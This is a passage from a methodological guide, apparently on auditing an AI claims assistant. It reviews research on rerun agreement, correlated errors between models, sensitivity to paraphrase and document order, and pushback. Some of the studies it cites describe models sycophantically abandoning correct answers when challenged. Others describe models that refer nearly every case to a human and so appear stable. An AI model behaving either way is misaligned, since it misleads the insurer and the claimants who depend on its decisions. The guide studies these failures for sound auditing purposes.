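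They also used the average similarity between an output and the others as a confidence score. The best version had an AUROC of 0.85 on CoQA (questions about passages of text), 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.76 on Spider, compared with 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62 for the average token probability. A score that recorded only whether an answer was unanimous would have an AUROC of 0.5 + (*r* − *w*)/2, which is 0.80 for the assistant with a *w* of 30% and 0.55 for the one with a *w* of 80%.

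This is solid evidence that agreement and correctness go together on average, but some of the effect comes from how the outputs were scored. In question answering and summarisation, an output counted as right if it shared enough words with a reference text, and the main measure of similarity between outputs was also word overlap. Two outputs that both overlap with the same reference will tend to overlap with each other. The text-to-SQL results are more convincing because a query counted as right only if it returned the right result.

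Xiao and colleagues drew five outputs at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They found that mixing temperatures also strengthened the effect, compared with a fixed temperature of 0.25. An auditor who reruns the assistant at its original temperature setting should expect a weaker effect.

A difference in averages is also weak evidence about any single question. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, Xiao and colleagues had to pool five or six questions per group before 60% of the groups passed the Sim-any test. The hypothesis may still hold for the rest, because one question often provides too little data for a significant result. An auditor with only one claim to check would often have too little data for the same reason.

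The hypothesis held less strongly for a fine-tuned model on two text-to-SQL datasets. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may have made the wrong outputs less varied, but the comparison model also differed in other ways. An insurer that fine-tunes its assistant on old claims could be raising both its accuracy and *w*.

### Errors that every rerun repeats

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model gives in every rerun. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, identified such errors on two sets of short questions, TriviaQA and the science set SciQ. They took each model's answer at temperature 0, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5, and labelled a wrong answer self-consistent if all 16 meant the same by two-way entailment. (Fifteen matching draws still leave up to an 18% share for other answers, so some of these errors may not have been fully stable.)

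For each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they built one test set in which every wrong answer was a self-consistent error and another in which none was. They then measured how well several methods told right answers from wrong ones. The ranges cover the four models and both question sets:

| Method | AUROC, other errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
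| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is correct | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost entirely from how the researchers chose the errors. Every self-consistent error has an entropy of 0, so a right answer can at best tie with it, and the AUROC is half the fraction of right answers on which all samples agree. If they agree on 90% of the right answers, the AUROC is 0.45. It could exceed 0.5 only if the researchers computed the entropy from different samples or groups than they used to select the errors. The figures therefore illustrate that agreement can't be used to detect these errors, but they don't measure how often the errors occur.

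The other three rows are more informative because those methods don't count reruns, so they aren't bound to fail on self-consistent errors. They all still did worse on these errors, even the classifier with access to internal states. The model apparently processes such an error much like a correct answer. Asking the model whether its answer was correct still helped somewhat, but this version required token probabilities, and for one model on SciQ it was hardly better than chance.

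Tan and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama models of nine sizes, from 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, larger models made far fewer of the errors that vary between reruns, but they made about as many or slightly more self-consistent errors, where a model repeats the same wrong answer.

Suppose a small assistant gets 20 claims in 100 wrong, 6 of them unanimously, and a larger one gets 10 wrong, also 6 of them unanimously. Then *w*, the share of errors that are unanimous, is 30% for the smaller assistant and 60% for the larger one. Disagreement occurs on 14 of the smaller assistant's errors but only 4 of the larger one's. Unanimity raises the probability that a decision is right from 80% to 92% for the smaller assistant, and from 90% to 93% for the larger one. The larger assistant is better overall, but rerunning it adds much less information about whether a decision is right.

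The largest models in that comparison are well behind today's, so it is unclear whether the pattern holds for current models. Even so, an insurer that switches to a better model has reason to measure *w* again instead of assuming that the new model's agreement is better evidence.

### Training that makes outputs alike

Tan and colleagues suggest that self-consistent errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases introduced by supervised training, but they did not test either explanation. Developers turn a base model, which has learned only to continue text, into an assistant by training it on example replies and often also on pairs of replies where one is marked as preferable. In *The Alignment Tax*, a single-author preprint, Liu (2026) argues that this training makes a model's outputs so alike that comparing them can become useless.

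The main experiment used 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a set about common misconceptions. Liu drew ten outputs per question at temperature 1 and counted the questions for which all ten fell into one group. This happened for 1.0% of questions with the base version of Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the instruct version, which was trained as an assistant. Both versions ran on the same questions at the same numerical precision, so the difference is good evidence that the later training made Qwen's outputs more alike.

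The effect was far smaller in other models. The rate was 5.5% for the instruct version of LLaMA-3.2-3B, 1.0% for Mistral-7B and 0.5% for Tulu-3. For Zephyr, whose intermediate versions are public, it rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after training on example replies and 4.0% after training on preferences. Some aspect of Qwen's training, or of the model itself, must matter more than preference training alone.

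The rate also depends heavily on how the outputs are compared:

| Comparison of the ten outputs | TruthfulQA questions | Rate of a single group |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, with three NLI models | First 200 | 6.0–9.0% |
| Overlap of character pairs | First 200 | 28.5% |
| Overlap of character pairs | All 790 | 40% |
| Embeddings | All 790 | 79% |

Liu calls overlap of character pairs the most conservative measure, but entailment gave a much lower rate of repetition on the same questions. The rate also depends on output length. Most of the experiments cut outputs off at 40 tokens, and raising the limit to 200 on 50 questions reduced the rate from 32% to 8%. A later run with 200-token outputs found a rate of 33.5%, but it measured similarity with embeddings and tested Mistral-7B, a model for which character overlap had given 1.0% on shorter outputs. The results depend so much on the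 method that neither 40% nor 79% can be used to estimate how often a model repeats itself in meaning.

Liu also reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.500 on the questions where all outputs formed one group. Every answer to those questions has an entropy of 0, so they all tie, and the AUROC would be 0.5 whether 1% or 99% of the answers were wrong. Liu acknowledges that the result holds by construction, yet the preprint presents it as a central finding. The entropy of the token probabilities did a little better on these questions, with an AUROC of 0.603, but many current models don't provide those probabilities.

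Unanimous outputs can be useful evidence even when they are common. Liu advises against relying on repeated samples if the outputs form a single group on more than 5% of questions. The assistant with a *w* of 30% would fail that test because it is unanimous on 78% of claims, yet its unanimity is useful evidence. The base version of Qwen3-14B would pass, but its ten outputs formed more than nine groups on average, and disagreement on almost every question can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The insurer needs separate unanimity rates for right and wrong decisions.

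### Where agreement on a wrong answer comes from

Reruns that agree on a wrong answer might do so because the question has an attractive wrong answer, which each rerun reaches independently with high probability. They might also depend on each other in some further way. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, estimated how much of the agreement the attractive answer explains. Their data consist of batches of 32 or 50 samples, with several batches for most questions. For each batch whose most frequent answer was wrong, they:

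1. Used the other batches for the same question to estimate how often the model was right and which wrong answers it preferred.
2. Simulated batches of independent samples with those probabilities.
3. Kept the simulated batches whose most frequent answer was wrong.
4. Compared the average agreement in the simulated batches with the agreement in the real ones.

*Coverage* is the ratio of simulated to real agreement. A coverage of 1 means independent draws with a fixed preference reproduce all the agreement. In five open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, coverage was between 1.00 and 1.06 on both AIME and GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Zhang and colleagues show that estimating the preferences from few batches pushes the ratio slightly above 1. In the GPT-4.1 family, coverage was 0.81 to 0.93 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.59 to 0.78 on AIME.

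The data can't show that GPT-4.1's errors have an additional shared cause, as Zhang and colleagues say, because model family and sampling method changed together. They ran the open models with one prompt and one temperature. The GPT-4.1 results came from a public dataset that 53 participants in a university course had collected, each with their own prompts and with no record of the temperature.

Differences between prompts could produce the gap without any dependence between samples. Suppose half the prompts lead to the answer 12 in 90% of samples, and the other half lead to 15 just as often. Each real batch shows 90% agreement, but pooling the batches gives an even split between 12 and 15. A simulation from that estimate shows only about 50% agreement, so coverage would be roughly 0.56. Zhang and colleagues found that letting preferences vary between batches in a simulation more than accounted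 for the missing agreement on AIME. On both benchmarks, coverage was also lowest in the setting with the most batches per question, which fits this explanation.

Reruns of the open models behaved like independent draws, as the formulas for intervals and majority votes assume, but a wrong answer came up most often. Across the settings that Zhang and colleagues examined, answers with high agreement were right between 42% and 83% of the time, which was 1.2 to 3.6 times the usual accuracy.

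### When a model approves its own output

An insurer might instead give the assistant its own letter and ask whether the decision follows the policy. This tests a different kind of consistency from agreement between reruns. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) studied this kind in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, using 10 models and 491 concepts, such as Bayes' rule and myocardial infarction. In each test, they asked a model to produce something with a certain property, then asked the same model whether the result had it.

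In one test, each model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the right answer, then tries to answer it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.40 on this test and 0.89 on one that asked them to recognise a valid example they had written.

Models with higher consistency scores reproduced more of the medical errors that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy on medical exam questions. An increase of 0.1 in the score went with about 12% higher odds of reproducing an error.

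The evidence linking consistency to correct answers is weak. It comes from differences between only ten models (*p* = 0.036), and much of it depends on a single test, in which a model gives a right answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges that reasoning. Within a model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes involving that concept (*p* = 0.66). A model that tends to answer "yes" would also score well on many of the tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency.

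The study therefore doesn't show that consistency causes errors, but it also gives no evidence that a model which reliably approves its own work makes fewer of them. If the assistant approves its letter about the ceiling, the auditor should ask how often it also approves letters known to be wrong, since that rate plays the same role as *w*.

### Asking a second model

If one model keeps repeating an error, a different model may not make it. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

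One way to improve error detection is to give one model's answer to a second model and train a classifier on the internal states of both. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on SciQ, this raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.845 with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the second model, and to 0.879 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The larger Llama model reached 0.874 alone, and a Qwen model of similar size reached 0.869. Most of the gain in this case seems to have come from using a stronger model rather than one from another family.

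An auditor with black-box access can instead send the claim to a second model and compare the decisions. Results from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, make this look less promising. They compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
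|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

The 60% and the 9.6% are compatible because they are percentages of different sets of cases. Kim and colleagues considered only cases where both models were wrong, while Tan and colleagues considered every self-consistent error of the first model, including those where the second model was right. If the second model were wrong on 16% of those questions and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of these cases, it would share 9.6% of the errors. The formats also differ, since two models that miss a multiple-choice question have only a few wrong options to choose from, whereas a free-text question allows many. An insurer that permits only "pay", "refuse" and "refer" is closer to the multiple-choice case.

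More accurate models made more similar errors. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. If each were one standard deviation more accurate, the figure would be about 74%. Faulty answer keys may explain some of this, because two accurate models that both give the right answer are both marked wrong if the key is mistaken. The questions that accurate models still miss may also be the ones with an especially attractive wrong option.

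Choosing a model from another supplier reduces the overlap in errors but doesn't guarantee independence. Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed on errors more often. Yet one of the closest pairs on Helm was a Google model and one from a company called Writer. They gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

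They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to an insurer's work than answering exam questions is. For pairs of models from different companies, the differences between each model's ratings and a human's had an average correlation of about 0.65. This probably overstates how similar the models' errors are, since any mistake in the human rating affects both differences in the same way.

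The effect on the claims example depends on how many unanimous errors the second model repeats. Take the assistant with a *w* of 80%, which makes 720 right and 160 wrong unanimous decisions per 1,000 claims, and suppose the second model agrees with 80% of the right ones:

| Unanimous errors that the second model repeats | Right decisions both models reach | Wrong decisions both models reach | Accuracy when they agree |
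|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 576 | 15 | 97% |
| 50% | 576 | 80 | 88% |

Even if the second model repeated half of the first model's errors, adding it would help more than rerunning the first model again, since the first model's unanimous answers were right 82% of the time. Adding it also takes more human time, because people have to check the claims on which the models disagree. There would be 289 such claims if the second model repeated 9.6% of the first model's errors, and 224 if it repeated half. The first model would have been right on 144 claims in either case.

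The insurer can measure the overlap by sending the second model claims on which the assistant is known to be unanimously wrong. If the second model repeats none of 20 such errors, the 95% upper bound on the share it would repeat is 14%. The insurer can't get this figure by comparing the two models on unchecked claims. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, the resulting scores overstated the accuracy of models less accurate than that one, because shared errors counted as correct.

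Models can also make the same error because they received the same defective input. If the scanned policy lacks its last page, which contains the endorsement excluding old roofs, every model will miss that exclusion, regardless of who developed the model. The auditor should therefore check that the endorsement is in the file before interpreting any agreement between the two models.

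## Testing whether the decision survives irrelevant changes

Rerunning the same input can't show whether a decision depends on the input's wording or the order of its documents, because changing either makes the model compute a new distribution. These changes can affect the output much more than rerunning does. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score progress towards a written instruction from a series of images. When the researchers ran 300 cases ten times each with the same wording, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09, compared with 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction.

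A low temperature can keep reruns from revealing this sensitivity while also increasing its effect. Suppose a small rewording lowers the probability of "pay" from 0.51 to 0.49 and raises "refuse" by the same amount. At temperature 1, this changes the decision in about one letter in fifty, but near temperature 0, where the assistant picks the likelier word, it changes the decision in every letter.

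### Choosing and checking the changes

The auditor starts by listing changes that should make no difference to the claim. Each one can alter the meaning by accident:

| Change | Example | Possible accident |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Some tiles had slipped, possibly years earlier" becomes "Some tiles were out of place, perhaps for years" | Leaving out "perhaps" turns a possibility into a finding |
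| Order of options | "Refer, refuse or pay" instead of "pay, refuse or refer" | The instructions may tell the assistant to take the first option that applies |
| Order of documents | The surveyor's notes come before the claim form | "The form above" now points to the wrong document |
| Layout | The policy is plain text instead of a table | An exclusion may lose its link to the section it limits |
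| Template | "Decide this claim" becomes "Please assess the following claim and give a decision" | "Assess strictly" would ask for a different standard |

A program can confirm that a reordered file contains the same text, but paraphrases need a check for meaning. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly strict one. GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased test questions, and a filter removed any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether each remaining version asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model tested for entailment in both directions. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the process on 92.4% to 98.0% of them, depending on the question set. An auditor testing a single claim can read every version instead.

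The test then has four steps:

1. Fix the versions and the rule for extracting a decision before running anything.
2. Run each version several times, in fresh contexts and with the original settings.
3. Rerun the unchanged input just as many times, mixing these runs in with the others so that a change at the provider affects all versions alike.
4. Compare how often decisions differ across versions with how often they differ between reruns of one version.

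Many published studies omit the third step and run each version once at temperature 0. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026), for example, defines paraphrase consistency as the share of paraphrases that produce the most common answer, and states that always picking the most likely token eliminates sampling noise. This is too optimistic for a hosted model, because how the server batches requests can change the output even at temperature 0.

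### The rerun control

Suppose the true shares for the unchanged claim are 0.7 for "pay", 0.2 for "refuse" and 0.1 for "refer". Two reruns then give different decisions 46% of the time, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, as in the degree measure. The auditor now compares letters from the original file with letters from paraphrased files and finds that their decisions differ 60% of the time. Rewording accounts for only 14 of those 60 percentage points, because two letters from the same file already differ 46% of the time. It would therefore be wrong to report that rewording changes the decision in 60% of cases.

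Those 14 points could mean two quite different things:

| Effect of paraphrasing | Original against paraphrase | Two reruns of one paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Five paraphrases out of nine swap the shares of "pay" and "refuse", and four change nothing | 60% | 46% |
| All nine give shares of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 | 60% | 65% |

In the top row, some wordings reverse the assistant's usual decision. In the bottom row, "pay" leads under every wording, but the assistant is less consistent on the paraphrases. To separate the two, the auditor can subtract the average of both files' rerun rates instead of the original's alone. If *p* and *q* are the shares for an original and a paraphrase, this gives

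$$\Big(1-\sum_k p_kq_k\Big)-\frac12\Big[\Big(1-\sum_k p_k^2\Big)+\Big(1-\sum_k q_k^2\Big)\Big]=\frac12\sum_k(p_k-q_k)^2$$

which is zero only when the shares are identical. Averaged over the paraphrases, it is 14 points in the top row and 5 in the bottom row.

When disagreement is calculated from actual reruns, each letter should be compared only with the others, because a comparison between two files never pairs a letter with itself. If ten reruns give "pay" seven times, "refuse" twice and "refer" once, 23 of the 45 pairs of letters disagree, or 51%. Including self-comparisons would lower this to 46% and so overstate the effect of wording by 5 points. With only ten runs per version, chance can also affect the result considerably. The auditor can measure how much by shuffling the letters among the versions, as in the test for a changed API.

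An auditor who suspects that a particular feature affects decisions also needs to control for rewording. Suppose claims written in an anxious tone seem to get more refusals. Rewriting a calm claim to sound anxious changes its wording too, and any rewording might have had the same effect. *Compared to What?* (2026) reports that on MedPerturb, a set of altered medical texts, 14 effects were larger than the variation between reruns of an unchanged prompt, but 12 of those could not be distinguished from the effect of ordinary paraphrasing. The auditor should therefore compare the anxious versions with calm paraphrases as well as with reruns.

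### Paraphrased questions

Faghih and colleagues gave 13 models, including GPT-4.1 and several Qwen 3 models, their paraphrases of questions from two factual sets and two mathematics sets. They ran each version once with deterministic decoding. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but the answers to individual questions changed much more. Their *mismatch rate* is the fraction of questions where the answer to the original wording gets a different label from the majority answer across wordings. For GPT-4.1, it was 13.9% on the factual set SimpleQA, 9.1% on TruthfulQA, 4.9% on MATH-500 and 3.1% on the school mathematics set GSM8K.

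Accuracy can stay the same while answers change, because gains and losses cancel. Qwen-3 1.7B answered 65 of 385 TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording, and its majority answer was also right on 65. But 22 right answers had become wrong or missing, and 22 others had become right. In another 45 questions, about half of all the mismatches, neither answer was right, and the model moved between a wrong answer and declining to answer. The paper's abstract describes the mismatch rate as alternation between correct and incorrect answers, which overstates how often wording decided whether this model was right.

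A stricter measure counts a question as correct only if the model answers every version correctly. On GSM8K, this lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 94.0% to 70.0%. Some of that drop probably comes from bad paraphrases. Human annotators disagreed with the filter on 7.6% of GSM8K pairs, and each question had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If the errors fell at random, about half the questions would include at least one version with a changed meaning, which is enough to fail the test. The mismatch rate is less sensitive to these errors because a single bad paraphrase rarely changes the majority answer. It still fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 when the researchers also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase.

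Reasoning before the answer reduced the average mismatch rate in the Qwen 3 models, but not on every dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 15.7% to 8.0% on TruthfulQA but rose from 16.3% to 20.2% on SimpleQA.

Faghih and colleagues also had models write their own paraphrases and then answer with all of them in view. Six of seven models gave more right answers on SimpleQA this way, but partly because they declined less often. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. An insurer that wants doubtful claims referred to a person should be wary of this technique.

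### Repeated judgments

Companies often use one language model to judge which of two outputs is better, a task much like the assistant's choice between decisions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare the same two responses 50 times on each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that question. This rate exceeded 20% on eight questions for each judge, but was zero on eight questions for one judge and ten for the other. The pairs were closely matched in quality, so judges may well be steadier when one response is plainly better.

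Yagubyan's 13.6% "flip rate" isn't the probability that two runs differ. If three outcomes had shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, his measure would give 30%, but two runs would differ 46% of the time. The 50 trials also weren't exact reruns, because the order of the two responses varied at random, so any preference for a particular position is mixed in with the sampling noise.

The same difficulty affects his test at temperature 0, where the flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to variation in how the provider runs the model, but if the order of the responses kept changing, that could explain some of them too. An auditor can avoid the ambiguity by running each order separately, ten times with "pay" listed first and ten times with it last.

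Yagubyan also reworded the judge's instructions without changing their meaning and ran ten of the questions 20 times with each version. The most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 combinations of judge and question. Some of these changes may be due to chance. If a judge prefers one response in 60% of trials, two batches of 20 with the same instructions produce opposite majorities about 19% of the time. A second batch with the original instructions would have shown how many changes to expect by chance.

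### Stable under paraphrase, unstable under templates

A model that passes a paraphrase test can still fail a test that uses another kind of rewording. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models whether a fixed procedure could check a condition in a rule or checking it required judgment. A program can check that a firm keeps its logs for 24 months, for example, but not that a disclosure is "adequate". Some conditions were borderline, meaning that the models disagreed about them, and others were clear.

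Rhodes tested each model with paraphrases written and checked by another model, and with fixed templates that put neutral wording around the condition. The table gives the percentage of conditions on which a model contradicted itself:

| Model | Paraphrases, borderline | Paraphrases, clear | Templates, borderline | Templates, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
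| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

GPT-4o looked fairly stable under paraphrase because it answered "needs judgment" almost every time. Rhodes concludes that the templates ended this pattern. An assistant that refers nearly every claim to a person could mislead an insurer in the same way, because it would pass almost any paraphrase test even if it never applied the policy. Before treating stability as a good sign, the auditor should therefore check that the assistant gives different decisions on claims that differ in substance.

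Claude Sonnet had the opposite pattern, with clear excess instability only under paraphrase. Rhodes claims that every model has some rewording that makes its borderline labels much noisier than its clear ones. Llama's results don't fit this claim, because when templates changed, Llama contradicted itself more often on clear conditions than on borderline ones.

These percentages count a condition if any two versions get different labels, so random variation makes them rise with the number of versions even when wording has no effect. Ten reruns of the unchanged ceiling claim would include at least two different decisions 97% of the time. Rhodes ran the models at temperature 0 and has some evidence that this variation was small. When he reran the same input months after the main experiment, the three models that had not been updated changed only 0.6% to 2.8% of their labels. Restating the instructions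 as a procedure changed far more, between 6.6% and 16.3% of each model's labels, although the borderline conditions may have varied more than average on reruns.

### Counterarguments

Unlike a paraphrase, a challenge to the assistant's letter may contain new information. The assistant should reconsider a refusal if the householder sends a dated photograph of the tiles lying flat a week before the storm, but "I think you're wrong" alone gives it no new reason to change its decision. Combining results from challenges and paraphrases would therefore count some good corrections as failures.

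Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026), in *Who Flips?*, tested arguments without social pressure. They instructed a model to write an argument for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In a new session, they asked the model the question and, if it answered correctly, showed it the argument and asked again. They turned reasoning off and ran this on 2,052 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic subjects. Qwen3.5-35B gave up 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%.

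The arguments made a case for a wrong option without adding new evidence. Their length made little difference on average. Telling the model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the flip rate for all seven models, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 for Qwen3.5-4B. So when an auditor pastes an old letter into a new conversation, the assistant may defer to it more if the letter is presented as its own. Flip rates also varied by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes. This suggests that a model would be easier to argue out of its decision on a claim that depends on the meaning of "storm damage" than on one that depends on a date.

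The experiment has no control in which the researchers asked again without an argument, so it can't show how many answers would have changed anyway. They also challenged only right answers. Llama-3.1-8B might have accepted 97% of arguments for the right answer too, in which case its flip rate would measure how readily it follows any argument, true or false. Nikeghbal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this.

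### Pushback with a matched control

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, supply both missing comparisons. They replayed a question, the model's answer and one line of pushback, then asked for the answer again. In the control they deleted the pushback and left every other character the same. The effect of the line is

$$\Delta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_{i,\text{line}}-r_{i,\text{control}}\right)$$

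where $r_i$ is the fraction of replays of item *i* in which the answer changes. If the assistant changes 30% of its decisions after a complaint and 26% when somebody merely asks again, the complaint accounts for 4 points. The control matters in practice, because on the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved away from its answer in up to 26% of replays without any pushback.

Huang and Zhang's study covers eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and about 760,000 replays. On 240 short moral dilemmas, they compared users who stated the opposite opinion with users who only disputed the answer. The rate at which GPT-5-mini changed its answer rose by 38.1 points after a fairly confident opinion and by 4.7 after a mild dispute. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more affected by the dispute, with increases of 13.1 and 21.7 points. Across ten models, the rankings under opinions and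 under disputes had an average correlation of −0.01, so testing one kind of pushback gives almost no information about which models will resist the other.

The answer format also mattered. When the researchers asked for "yes" or "no", models under pressure often shifted towards "no" whatever the question was. This shows up when a model is asked separately whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable, because "no" means opposite things. The auditor could likewise ask both "Should the insurer pay?" and "Should the insurer refuse?"

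### What one flip rate conceals

Two assistants can have the same flip rate after pushback but end with different accuracy. Suppose each can only pay or refuse a claim, decides 80 of 100 claims correctly, and changes 20 decisions after pushback, for a flip rate of 20%. If one changes all 20 of its wrong decisions, it ends with 100 right, while the other ends with 60 if it changes 20 right decisions.

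The results were similar on the arithmetic problems, where Huang and Zhang knew the right answers. When the pushback was a fairly confident opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 points. For most of the civil pushback lines, it wrote out a new calculation in 70% to 91% of replies, compared with 15% without pushback, and usually reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. When it replied to pushback without showing a calculation, it changed the answer 98% of the time.

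An average also mixes easy cases with close ones. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its moral verdicts 25.5 points more often under the opinion line than in the control. On the ten dilemmas where its repeated answers had been most divided, the difference was 91.7 points. On dilemmas where all 21 repeated answers had agreed, the difference was still 17.5 points, so unanimous reruns don't guarantee that a decision will survive the opinion line.

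A stable answer can also be poorly founded. Huang and Zhang replaced some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers with written calculations that contained a deliberate error. When challenged, the model kept these wrong answers more often than wrong answers stated without a calculation. The result covers only one model and 21 problem settings, so it may not generalize, but it is a reason not to treat the fact that a model keeps defending a well-argued answer as proof that the answer is right.

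### Turning perturbations into a confidence score

The tests so far measure robustness. SPUQ (*sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification*) uses the same kind of data to estimate whether one answer is correct. According to Wang and Zhang, it changes the temperature and the prompt. The prompt changes include rewriting the input, inserting extra tokens and rewriting the system message. SPUQ then combines the results in one of two ways.

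Across samples, confidence in the original answer depends on how closely the answers to the altered inputs match it. If the decision in the saved letter is "pay", and the decisions in the letters for five altered inputs are "pay", "pay", "refuse", "pay" and "refer", three of the five match, so exact matching gives a score of 0.6.

*Within samples*, the model states a confidence with each answer and SPUQ averages them:

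$$C=\frac{1}{M+1}\sum_{i=0}^{M}c(x_i,y_i)$$

Here $x_0$ is the original input, the other $x_i$ are the *M* altered ones, and $c(x_i,y_i)$ is the stated confidence in the answer to each. This average can mislead because each term is the confidence in a different letter's decision. If the assistant states 0.9 in all six letters, the score is 0.9 even though the decision in two of them is not to pay. The version that compares answers is better suited to judging whether the *saved* decision is right.

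*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that sampling across paraphrases of a prompt improved calibration without lowering accuracy, and it introduces a measure of how much uncertainty comes from sensitivity to the prompt. Calibration also depends on how the auditor alters the prompt and measures text similarity, so *SPUQ* (2024) compares different ways of doing each.

The rerun control is still needed alongside SPUQ's score of 0.6. An assistant that pays in 70% of reruns would score 0.7 on average even if wording had no effect, so most of the drop from 1 to 0.6 may come from variation between reruns. If the assistant overlooks the endorsement on old roofs in every version, all the letters will agree and the score will be 1 despite the mistake.

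### Choosing a set of changes and reporting it

The best changes to test are those that occur in the insurer's own claims. Surveyors phrase the same finding differently, customers upload documents in different orders, and software updates alter the layout. The set should include several kinds of change, because GPT-4o responded differently to paraphrases than to templates. A change that settles the meaning of an unclear policy term belongs in a separate test, because the decision may rightly depend on it.

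It is also better to fix the set of versions in advance than to search for one that changes the decision. A long enough search will usually find one, so finding it is weak evidence of how often the problem arises. An auditor who wants to generalise to other wordings also needs more than two, however many times each is run. Yagubyan's results give a rough guide to the number of runs needed per version. The majority answer from 3 trials matched the majority from 50 trials about 90% of the time, and 11 trials raised this to 95%, but the more variable questions needed 15 trials to reach even 90%.

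A report should give the counts for every version. Here is how it might look for the ceiling claim, with 20 invented runs per version:

| Version | Pay | Refuse | Refer | Differs from an original letter | Two reruns differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 | 4 | 2 | – | 48% |
| Paraphrase | 13 | 5 | 2 | 49% | 53% |
| New template | 12 | 5 | 3 | 52% | 58% |
| Surveyor's notes first | 4 | 14 | 2 | 71% | 48% |

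On average, letters from the three altered versions differ from the originals 57% of the time, 9 points above the rerun rate of 48%. The rows show that moving the surveyor's notes reversed the usual decision, while the paraphrase and the template had no detectable effect. Reporting only the average would instead suggest mild sensitivity to wording in general.

The report should also list the exact prompt versions, who checked their meaning, the model version, the temperature and the intervals for the shares. As with plain reruns, it should count outputs without a decision separately. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measures variation over ten random seeds separately from variation over 30 wordings. It leaves the seed variation undefined when a model returns fewer than two valid answers, so that nobody mistakes a refusal for perfect stability. Results from complaints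 and counterarguments should go in a separate table, along with a control that repeats the question without the challenge. Where someone has checked the claims, the table should also give separate rates for right and wrong decisions.

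## Restarting the reasoning from the middle

To find where in the text the assistant's decision became fixed, the auditor can cut the saved text partway through, have the model write the rest many times, and repeat this at later cuts. Reruns and altered inputs show only how often the decision changes, because the model starts from the beginning each time. Restarting partway through requires a model that can continue supplied text, such as gpt-oss on the insurer's own machines, and works best if the insurer kept the reasoning as well as the letter.

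### A curve along the saved text

At each cut, the auditor gives the model the claim file and the text so far, keeps the original settings, and extracts the decision from every continuation. If $y_{\le t}$ is the first *t* sentences of the saved text, the auditor is estimating

$$s_t(d) = P(d \mid x,\, y_{\le t})$$

which is the share of continuations that end in decision *d*. At *t* = 0 this is the ordinary answer share from full reruns. At the end of the letter it is 1 for the saved decision. Here is an invented reasoning trace for the ceiling claim:

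| Text kept, up to and including | Pay | Refuse | Refer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 1. "Rain came through the roof during the storm." | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 2. "Some tiles had slipped, possibly years earlier." | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
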